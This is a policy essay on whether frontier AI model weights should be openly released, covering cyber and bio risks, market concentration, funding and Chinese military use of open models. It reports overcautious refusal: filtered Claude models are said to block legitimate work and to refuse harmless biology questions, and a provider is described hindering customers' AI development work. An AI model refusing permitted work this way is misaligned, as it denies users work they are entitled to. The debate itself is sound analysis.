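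One week later, Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to everyone. Claude Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, but its filters sent risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had run internal and external tests and expected the filters to block some legitimate work at first. Existing Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Later that month, the US government froze access to both models with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return.

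The public waited nine weeks for a filtered model of this class. Vetted users still have access to the less restricted versions. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger programme for security professionals. It has not published the weights of any of these models.

Anthropic had said from the start that general access would depend on its safeguards, and it granted that access while defenders were still far from fixing most of the flaws. This is defensible for a closed model with filters, but a developer that published the weights would have to rely much more on the defenders' progress.

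### What the vulnerability counts show

Anthropic announced on 22 May, in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Outsiders cannot check the total or find out how many the partners have fixed, but some companies gave details. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the false-alarm rate to be lower than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

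Anthropic separately counts the flaws it finds in open-source software, which are easier to check. By May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 91 percent as real but only 62 percent as serious.

The people who maintain the software rated fewer of the flaws as serious than Claude did. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, audited the public records after almost five months in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. The records were also inconsistent, with Anthropic's dashboard listing 421 patched flaws and its detailed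 ledger showing 202.

Finding the flaws was easier than the work that followed. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the dashboard's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November. Both sets of figures cover open-source flaws of every severity, including some found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
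| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing new. The actual backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and some reports are false alarms. But even after a flaw is patched, users remain exposed until they install the patch.

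In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its finder makes it public. That period had ended for all of the May reports well before November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60 percent of the reports would still have had no known fix.

Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since attackers could use them, but it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that it has not changed the details.

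The counts are strong evidence that Mythos Preview could find many real flaws, and that a well-staffed company could use a few months' head start to fix many of its own. They don't establish that Glasswing prevented any attacks. Nobody knows how many of these flaws criminals would have found or been able to exploit.

They also suggest that the time was much less useful to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. By contrast, companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. Anthropic should probably have put more money into helping maintainers fix flaws and less into finding more.

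### Dangers that take years to defend against

Software is a fairly favourable case for the argument, because a developer can write a patch in days or weeks and send it to millions of machines. Biology may be a much less favourable one. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. He writes that defence would take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

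Suppose a closed model can help people make a dangerous virus, and its developer follows a generation rule, publishing each model once it has a better one. A year later, the developer publishes the model, but the vaccine is not ready and the stockpiles are incomplete. The model is no safer than it was a year earlier, and people who could not have made the virus before now can. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, one more release adds little risk, but in that case the delay has already failed to keep the ability from the public.

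Toner's best reply is that preparation can start before the model is finished. In early 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and she concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun. An early warning can add a year or more of preparation. Some defences, such as masks and DNA screening, can also be put in place faster than vaccines, although screening helps less if an attacker can use materials that are easy to get.

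Still, Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt in time to AI systems that escape human control.

This weakens the case for publishing a dangerous flagship later, but not the case for withholding it at first, since even a delay too short to produce a vaccine leaves time to buy masks. Developers could fix this by keeping a model with a dangerous ability closed until people can cope with that ability, however old the model is. They would then need to know how long the defence will take as well as what the model can do. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but public health experts would have to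 estimate how soon a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

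## The case for opening the strongest models too

The case for waiting rests on the assumption that renting a flagship from its developer is nearly as good as having the weights. Ben Brooks, formerly head of public policy at Stability AI, disputes this in a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. He describes an unannounced consensus among companies to publish models behind the frontier and sell access to the ones at it. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because stronger closed models existed, including its own GPT-5, which came out two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable ones. Brooks thinks that withholding these models to avoid risks nobody has demonstrated will make everyone else dependent on a few companies.

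Many supporters of open models stand to profit from them. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the July 2026 letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and 235 companies signed it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Artzi, an academic, admits to an interest too, since university research depends on open models.

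### Concentration of power

Three providers account for about 88 percent of US companies' production use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a startup that develops open-weight models, and the figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. Still, if most work comes to require the best AI, a few providers could decide its price and who may use it. Brooks calls this "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

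Providers already use some of this power. In its June 2026 report on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described new interventions it had introduced because recent models could speed up AI development. Willison (2026) links to a commentary titled "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know" and quotes Jeremy Howard, a prominent AI researcher, who complained that Anthropic was advancing the frontier itself while saying it would sabotage others who tried. Anthropic may have had a good safety reason, but it alone decided which customers' work to hinder.

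Governments can also cut off access through the company. When the US government froze access to Fable 5 that month, customers lost it at once. A week later, much about the reasons was still unknown to outsiders, as Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted. The government could not have switched off a model that customers had already downloaded.

Critics reply that publishing a model's weights lets more people use it but doesn't spread the power to build the next one. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the term: letting more people use AI, develop it, profit from it or govern it. Publishing weights helps most with use and somewhat with development and profit, but it gives the public no say in what Meta or Moonshot trains next. Brooks concedes that only a few rich companies may be able to build frontier models, and that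 they may stop giving them away.

Open release can also move the dependence to another country. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight. Mozilla found that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. But a developer has less power over people who have its models' weights. When DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 that month, customers could in principle move to another company hosting the same model.

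In his July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. He worries more that an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, in which case what other developers publish would hardly matter. This danger is serious, but it doesn't remove the concern about Anthropic's own power.

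Competition from a slightly weaker open model may be enough to limit that power. A customer who loses access to Fable 5 can switch to Kimi K3, and Mozilla puts the average lag between closed and open models at about four months. But the lag is this short because Moonshot published K3 while K3 was still its flagship. If every developer published only models it had already replaced, customers would have to switch to something older. So the concentration argument is a good reason for some developers to publish near-frontier models, but a weaker reason for all of them to do so.

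### The dispute over investment

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks open models threaten the funding for frontier AI. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI down. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that he also warned of "full AI communism" in a world dominated by open weights.

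He had explained the economics in a June essay, quoted by Willison (2026), about government delays to model releases. A developer recovers its costs in the few months after a model's release, before the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. Suppose a company earns an extra billion dollars a month while nobody can match its best model. If an open rival arrives after four months instead of eight, the company has four billion dollars less for the next model.

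Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the institute Ai2, responded to Ball in *Kimi K3*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He agrees with Ball that frontier companies will have less profit to reinvest and will raise less money because investors will value them lower. But he considers this a net good for society because cheaper models let more businesses adapt AI to their own needs, no single company gets to steer the technology, and people have more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring. He still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the most valuable companies in the world.

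Others doubt that total investment will fall. Lin Qiao, chief executive of Fireworks, says that a tenfold drop in cost leads to a hundredfold increase in use, according to Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners*. If so, customers would spend ten times as much on running models. Fireworks sells access to open models, so Qiao has a commercial interest in saying this, though Moonshot did have to stop taking new subscribers within days because it ran out of computing power. But the extra money would go to chipmakers and hosting companies, and the hosts would not have to spend any of it on training the next frontier model. Qiao's argument therefore doesn't refute Ball's narrower point that frontier developers would have less to invest.

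It is unclear how large the effect is, or whether it is bad. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible should count it as a drawback of openness, and people who fear rapid progress as a benefit. Publishing flagships immediately might delay each dangerous ability, but it would also give that ability to criminals on the same day as defenders.

### Who needs the strongest weights

Supporters of openness often argue that a permanent lag would leave researchers, small companies and poorer countries with second-rate tools. Mozilla's report opens with three examples of what open models can do for such groups. In New Zealand, a broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and its licence lets the communities that supplied the recordings keep them. East African farmers can use a model on their phones to check cassava plants for disease, even without a signal. A Swiss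 public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code.

These are good examples of independence, but none of them needed a flagship model. The cassava model has to be small enough to run on a phone because it is used in fields without reception. The broadcaster needed recordings of a language with no commercial market, and a stronger general model would not have supplied them.

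Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers also suggests that model ability seldom holds developers back. Only 17 percent named poor model performance as a challenge, while 27 percent named computing costs and 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance. Developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on tooling.

The lag matters most for long or demanding jobs. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that both open and closed models could handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, only closed models could handle those of eight to twelve hours, and neither could handle longer ones. In a comparison of professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. A law firm might well pay for the better work, but it could usually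 get it by renting the closed model.

For research, a model's age often matters less than what its developer publishes with it. Researchers studying how training data shapes a model need the data, which flagship developers rarely provide. The list of key open models for research in Lambert's October 2026 lecture includes fully open ones such as Pythia and OLMo, as well as several versions of Llama and Qwen, but not Kimi K3 or any DeepSeek model. The list is one researcher's selection, and universities may choose smaller models because they cannot afford to run larger ones. But Qwen became prominent even though Alibaba historically kept its largest models closed. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, according to Brooks.

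Some research needs the weights of the strongest models, though repeating an old experiment requires only the retired model it used. New behaviour may appear first in the most capable models, and scientists may have to examine the numbers inside them to find its cause. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) lists this work, known as mechanistic interpretability, among the benefits of open models for researchers. A developer could let outside scientists do it on the company's own servers without publishing the weights. But the developer would choose the scientists, and it could turn away its critics or stop a project that was going badly for the company. An independent body that decided who got access would solve much of this problem.

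Cyber defence is the hardest case for a policy of withholding flagship models, because a defender with a year-old model may miss flaws that an attacker with a new one can find. ORF Middle East objects that American companies give their most cyber-capable models to only a few hundred approved organisations, though nobody can predict which organisations attackers will target next. It concludes that most countries may have to build their defences on open models for now. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that restrictions also hinder startups and independent researchers who work for defenders.

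But publishing the model also gives it to attackers. A hospital in Kenya that gets the weights still needs people to find the flaws and others to fix them, and Project Glasswing showed how slow the fixing can be. Approving far more defenders, including foreign ones, would probably help the hospital more than publishing the weights. But the hospital would still depend on an American company, and might reasonably want an open model as a backup.

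### Outside scrutiny

Brooks argues that open models are easier to trust because auditors can probe them before anyone uses them. Auditors can look, for example, for hidden instructions that insert security holes into code, or for answers that repeat foreign propaganda. The July letter says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

This is a real advantage, but it doesn't always require open weights. The UK's AI Security Institute tests closed models, and reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that people can supervise an AI agent properly only if they can see what it did and why. It recommends open software and decision logs. A company can keep such logs for a closed model too, although they won't show what happened inside the model.

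Criminals can also keep using an unrepaired copy of an open model after someone finds and fixes a flaw. Amodei doubts the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

Andrew Ng, an AI educator and investor, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a closed model's safeguards can be a danger. His example is July's attack, after which safeguards kept closed models from helping Hugging Face, while an open model did help. But no open model matched the best closed ones at the time, so the incident is better evidence for having a good open model than for opening the flagships.

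### How much evidence a restriction needs

Brooks's main objection to withholding is that regulators haven't met the burden of proof. He argues that they should consider how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident they are in both estimates. He thinks their confidence is too low to justify restricting a technology with so many uses. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which he cites, found it unclear how AI would ultimately affect the balance between cyber attackers and defenders, or how it would affect real-world attempts to make pandemic viruses.

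In a conversation with Lawfare, he also objects to the assumption that limiting access is the main, and perhaps the only, defence against catastrophe. Banks can block payments to criminals, for example, and companies that make synthetic DNA can control who buys it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly argues that Washington and the industry spend heavily on restricting access and too little on making society resistant to attacks.

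Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but eight months later Mythos Preview made that hard to believe about hacking. A more basic problem with his standard is that the best evidence of harm may come only after publication, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. This weakens his comparison of AI to groceries and electricity, since a shop can recall bad food.

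Brooks does accept some precautions. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to have outsiders test a model, share the findings with government institutes and document why they decided to release it. Amodei also wants both open and closed models tested before release. The disagreement is mostly about inconclusive tests, after which Brooks would let the developer publish and a more cautious regulator would make it wait.

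In April 2026, Lambert replied to the alarm over Mythos in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalled that people had feared open models after GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that both times the fears had passed. He also pointed out that an attacker needs suitable tools and expensive hardware as well as the weights. Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos might have eight trillion parameters and require about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. Most teenagers couldn't afford that, but a criminal gang hoping for a ransom of several million dollars could.

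In July, Lambert wrote that publishing Mythos would have had relatively minor consequences. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities, he largely stood by that view but was "nervous about it" (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

Lambert, one of the best-known advocates of open models, opposes bans on them but does not want developers to publish the strongest ones straight away. In April he called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing", and in July he still wanted the best models to stay closed for several months.

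### Whether open developers should follow the same law

Brooks argues that laws written with closed models in mind put open developers at a disadvantage. A closed developer can comply with export controls by checking its customers, but an open developer doesn't know who its users are. Some laws also exempt models that cost little to train. Brooks thinks that near the frontier, a small improvement to an open model can end this exemption and expose the developer to liability of uncertain size for what strangers do with the model.

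David Atkinson, a former lawyer for Ai2, takes the opposite view. He argues that open developers want exemptions from laws that closed ones must obey, and have not shown that their models are more beneficial. In his view, a company that trains on pirated books infringes copyright whether it sells the model or gives it away. He also doubts that open models have weakened the dominant companies.

Atkinson would make one exception, for scientific research. To qualify, a developer must be a nonprofit whose main purpose is research, not product development. It must also forbid commercial use, require people who build on its work to share the result on the same terms, and restrict access to verified researchers. Meta and Moonshot are for-profit companies, so they would not qualify, and neither would any developer that lets the public download its model. By contrast, the Manhattan Institute's *An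 American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, so that American developers can compete with Chinese ones.

Atkinson is right about duties before release. Openness makes it no harder to train on lawful data or to test a model for dangerous abilities, so there is no good reason to excuse open developers from either. Brooks has the better argument about duties after release. If a law requires every developer to monitor its users, a closed developer can hire staff to do it, while an open developer can comply only by not publishing. Lawmakers may decide that a particular model is dangerous enough to keep unpublished, but they should then restrict its release explicitly and explain the danger.

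## The dispute over models with military uses

Lawmakers could cite the danger that a hostile army will use the model. Some people see this as a reason never to publish a model with serious military uses, however old it gets. Published weights cannot be recalled and are open to everyone, including the Chinese and Russian armed forces. A military advantage also lasts only while the other side lacks it. Patients at two competing hospitals all benefit when both hospitals get the same diagnostic model, but an army loses its lead when a hostile army gets the same targeting model.

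The argument supports withholding a model until no likely enemy would gain from it, but not withholding it forever. A country also loses its lead when a rival trains an equally good model, and publishing the model then gives that rival nothing new. Publication could still help weaker enemies, such as an armed group that could not train a model itself. For some weapons, it could take decades before no likely enemy would benefit.

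### The Manhattan Project comparison

Vinod Khosla, an investor whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, made a well-known version of this argument in March 2024. After another investor, Marc Andreessen, accused him on X of lobbying to ban open-source AI research, Khosla answered, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He added that the US had to win a "tech economic war" with China (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker over open vs. closed AI*). In a post quoted in IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, he accepted that sharing work widely brings the fastest progress and suits basic science, but said AI was not basic science.

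Andreessen replied that if AI were like the atomic bomb, OpenAI would need the Manhattan Project's security, with vetted staff, constant surveillance and armed guards. He thought spies could bribe the cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops, and he assumed China was already downloading the labs' work every night. He then said "AI isn't nukes, it's math" and called the comparison absurd.

Andreessen gave no evidence of nightly theft, but he was right that withholding a model protects a military lead only if spies can't steal the weights. Khosla agreed that the government should help the leading labs with security. The risk of theft is a much stronger reason to improve security than to release the weights. Calling AI mathematics is also a weak argument for release, because bomb designs are information too, and governments keep them secret.

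A better objection is that the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb doesn't exist for AI. A country with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, which other countries can intercept. West Point's Modern War Institute points out that AI chips are sold around the world and that the leading labs publish many of their methods. A rival can therefore train its own model, and secrecy may not preserve a lead for long. But this difference also makes publishing weights riskier in one respect than publishing a bomb design, because a foreign army can use a downloaded model without any rare material.

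### An exclusive period for the Pentagon

Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) that the Pentagon's lead depends on American companies staying ahead, because it builds its most advanced systems on commercial models. He worries that keeping weights closed does not protect this lead, since a rival can catch up by sending a closed model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this with millions of requests from thousands of fraudulent accounts.

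Elbaum thinks distillation probably explains a significant part of China's progress. China has about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and the US about three quarters, yet on the Arena leaderboard the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. He concedes that it would be hard to measure how much distillation contributed.

Elbaum proposes stationing Pentagon staff inside the leading labs. When they saw a major new ability coming, the military would negotiate a period of exclusive use before the public release, and the government would compensate the company for lost sales. Chinese companies could start copying the model within days of that release, but Elbaum expects the US to be launching the next generation by the time they finish.

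This is a plan for delay, like Toner's adaptation buffer, except that the armed forces would use the time to build the model into their own systems. A permanent rule would be expensive. If rivals can copy a model through its API, a government that wants to keep an ability to itself must also keep the public off the API, and the company then loses the sales that fund its next model. Elbaum does not ask for that. Khosla's comparison seems to imply permanent secrecy, but he did not propose a complete ban on open research either.

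### Which models would a ban cover?

Anyone who wants to ban publishing military models has to define them, which is easy in some cases and very hard in others.

A government can forbid anyone to publish a model trained on classified data, such as one the Pentagon might train on classified drone footage to recognise missile launchers. Officials can apply this rule by checking where the data came from, without measuring what the model can do. The rule makes sense because people can sometimes extract training data from a model's weights. But it would change little, because governments already punish people who leak classified information. Even keen supporters of open models accept secrecy here. Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer who wants the Pentagon to use more open models, writes that work with highly sensitive intelligence sources or advanced weapons will still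 need closed ones.

A general coding model that finds software flaws has military value but is much harder to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported fears that China may be only months from having its own models like Claude Mythos, which could help it break into American communications networks. But developers build such coding models to write software and train them largely on ordinary code, so a ban couldn't identify them as military by their purpose or training data. It would have to specify a level of hacking ability, which a developer could exceed unintentionally.

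A government might instead ban the publication of any model that an army uses in combat, which would cover general-purpose chatbots such as Claude. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of an American campaign called Operation Epic Fury. It used Claude through Maven, a targeting platform from the defence contractor Palantir. Claude's weights would help an enemy, but the enemy would still lack Maven, the American intelligence that goes into it and the aircraft to strike the targets.

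Translation models also have military uses, because armies need to understand intercepted messages and captured documents. But almost nobody would want to ban a model that translates between English and Chinese, since every army can already get such translations elsewhere. A ban might be easier to justify for a little-known language. In the Second World War, American marines based a code on Navajo because so few outsiders knew the language.

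A ban on models with "military uses" would cover far too many models. Governments would do better to ask how much risk a model would add in an enemy's hands. Chinese military researchers have used open models for several years, and their papers give some idea of this.

### What Chinese military researchers did with Llama

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers built on Meta's Llama and described in a 2024 paper. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported it for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. Two of the three institutions involved belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and answer questions for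 operational decisions, and hoped to use it later in strategic planning and command.

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes the tests, in which the researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave an accurate answer and Vicuna gave a wrong one. ChatBIT also scored higher on two standard measures of how closely a model's text matches a reference answer. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers' paper did not say whether anyone had put the model into service.

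Sunny Cheung, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found other projects that sound more like warfare. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second AI system adjusted the tactics moment by moment. In a simulation, the combination raised the system's scores by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in military exercises.

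Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the ban. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". A few days after the reports, Meta opened Llama to American national security work despite the same clause (Fortune, 2024). Until then, the clause may have restricted American agencies and contractors, which have to respect licences, more than it restricted the Chinese military.

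Dean Ball, who would later warn that open models threaten the funding of frontier AI, thought the alarm was ridiculous. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he called ChatBIT "easily the least impactful use case of AI" that he had ever written about there. The Llama model was 18 months old and ranked last of 155 on a popular leaderboard, while the best Chinese model ranked sixth. Of course a model trained on military documents answered questions about them better than one that had never seen them. (Reuters and Ball disagree about whether the model was Llama 2 or Llama 1. Ball is probably right, since Reuters dates its release to February 2023, when Meta published the first Llama.)

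More broadly, Ball argued that the Chinese military almost certainly uses open-source software that Western programmers maintain, and probably trains models with PyTorch, a programming library from Meta. He considered this a sign of American success, because the country whose tools everyone uses gets to set the standards. If the US banned open frontier models, he expected China to take over that role, especially in poorer countries. He did not claim to know whether AI would be more like weapons or like other software, and he accepted that frontier models might one day be too dangerous to publish.

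Ball is right about ChatBIT. His post does not discuss the jamming experiment, which is more worrying because it concerns a real task in air combat. But the experiment was a simulation, and there is no sign that the researchers needed Llama when Chinese companies had good models of their own. A larger weakness of all this evidence is that it comes mainly from published papers. An army would probably keep its most successful projects secret, so Llama could have been more useful to the PLA than the papers suggest.

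### From Llama to DeepSeek

By 2025 the PLA had moved to Chinese open models. Dozens of its procurement notices over six months asked for tools based on DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, though the platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. A designer of China's J-15 and J-35 fighter jets also said his team was using DeepSeek. One notice, reported in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek's models for intelligence, mainly because a Chinese defence contractor said it had supplied such a tool.

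A Reuters review that The Jerusalem Post published in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, or establish whether all the products in the documents existed. Some Chinese military experts warn that DeepSeek's models can be unstable, sometimes assign targets too aggressively, and have done well mostly in small tests.

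An American ban on publishing military models would not have affected any of this. It would matter only for models clearly better than those Chinese companies publish. China's policy also poses a problem for Khosla's argument. Its companies publish models that its army uses, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping presented the country as a champion of open-source AI. However, China trails the leader, so it has less of an advantage to lose by publishing.

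Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models. In August 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found widespread distillation, including from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers at a university with close links to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

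The most informative example comes from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare. Its researchers wanted help with sensitive military code but considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information. So they had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it inside military networks. With GPT-3.5's weights, they could have run it there directly. Without them, they had to do extra work and probably ended up with a worse tool, since a distilled model inherits only some of the original's abilities. Closed weights did not stop the unit, but this is good evidence that they slow an army down.

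### Why some officers want open models

Many people who care about American military strength want more open models. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that lawmakers considering limits on open models overlooked what the Pentagon might lose. It describes four expected benefits of open models.

1. **More suppliers.** Frontier models are so expensive to train that a few companies may come to dominate the market. Open models let smaller contractors compete. CSIS compares the danger to the mergers among American shipbuilders and aerospace companies, which came alongside large declines in the speed and capacity of defence production.
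2. **Cheaper maintenance.** A model in a military system may need retraining as conditions change. If only the developer has the weights, no other contractor can bid for this work. The US Army has learned to avoid such dependence with aircraft. For a new assault aircraft programme worth nearly $70 billion, it turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower and chose a company that offered all the technical data needed for repairs.
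3. **Security and reliability.** The Pentagon can run an open model on its own computers without having to certify an outside developer. Independent researchers can also look for security holes and study why a model makes things up, which one official called a "showstopper" for military use.
4. **Specialised uses.** Contractors can adapt open models to jobs that commercial developers neglect. CSIS gives the example of searching large collections of documents by meaning, where open models already led the rankings.

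CSIS calls this evidence preliminary, and most of it consists of analogies with ships, aircraft and older software. CSIS asks the Pentagon to compare open and closed models on the same tasks and to record where its systems already use open models.

In 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, two retired generals argued that depending on a vendor is a military risk. Major General James Marks, who once commanded the Army Intelligence Center, writes that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure. Marks (2026), in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, warns that the developer of a closed model can alter it, rewrite its rules or cut off access overnight. He cites Claude Fable 5, which reportedly refused harmless questions about biology, including basic ones about mitochondria. Forces could inspect an open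 model for security problems, adapt it to a mission and keep running it regardless of the developer's wishes.

Major General Robert Dees made a related argument in Fortune (2026). The US builds its own ships, designs its own weapons and keeps command of the systems behind its military power, and Dees thinks it should treat AI the same way. He expects more disputes like the one with Anthropic.

McSpadden adds that the Pentagon gains from the startups, universities and contractors that build on open models. He wants AI that helps officers plan the next day's air missions, mechanics return aircraft to service and supply staff foresee shortages. Some companies that sell to the military also support openness. Palantir signed July's letter against early restrictions on open models, as ComplexDiscovery noted.

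The generals' worry about vendors is reasonable, but the Pentagon needs only the weights for most of what they want. It could buy a copy of a closed model, as Microsoft did with GPT-3, along with the right to inspect, change and keep it. Elbaum reports that the Pentagon already has agreements to run leading closed models on classified networks with no outside connection. CSIS doubts that closed developers would let rival contractors work on their weights. Developers would also charge a lot for that access, but the Pentagon is a very large customer and can bargain.

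Publication does more for the wider group of companies and researchers McSpadden describes, because the Pentagon could not negotiate a separate licence for each of them. But an older model could probably handle much of the scheduling and supply planning on his list. A government could therefore let companies publish older general models, buy the weights of the newest ones for its own forces, and keep any version trained on military data secret.

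### The January 2025 rule on exporting weights

The US government has tried to control exports of model weights, but not their open release. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what would have been the first export control on AI model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives reasons close to Khosla's, citing a US intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military uses, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop.

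The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold to trigger government review. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model abroad, except to recipients based in approved countries. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained on chips under American export control.

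BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) shows how seriously the government took the theft of model weights. To get approved status, foreign data centres had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. The limits were stricter where a thief could extract the whole model in six months or less. Selling access through an API remained legal, so the rule would not have stopped distillation.

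The control would not have stopped publication either, because it excluded open-weight models that the public can freely download, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. The guidelines for data centres also say that nothing in them should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American company might therefore have needed a licence to send its flagship model to one foreign customer but not to publish the same weights for everyone, including the PLA.

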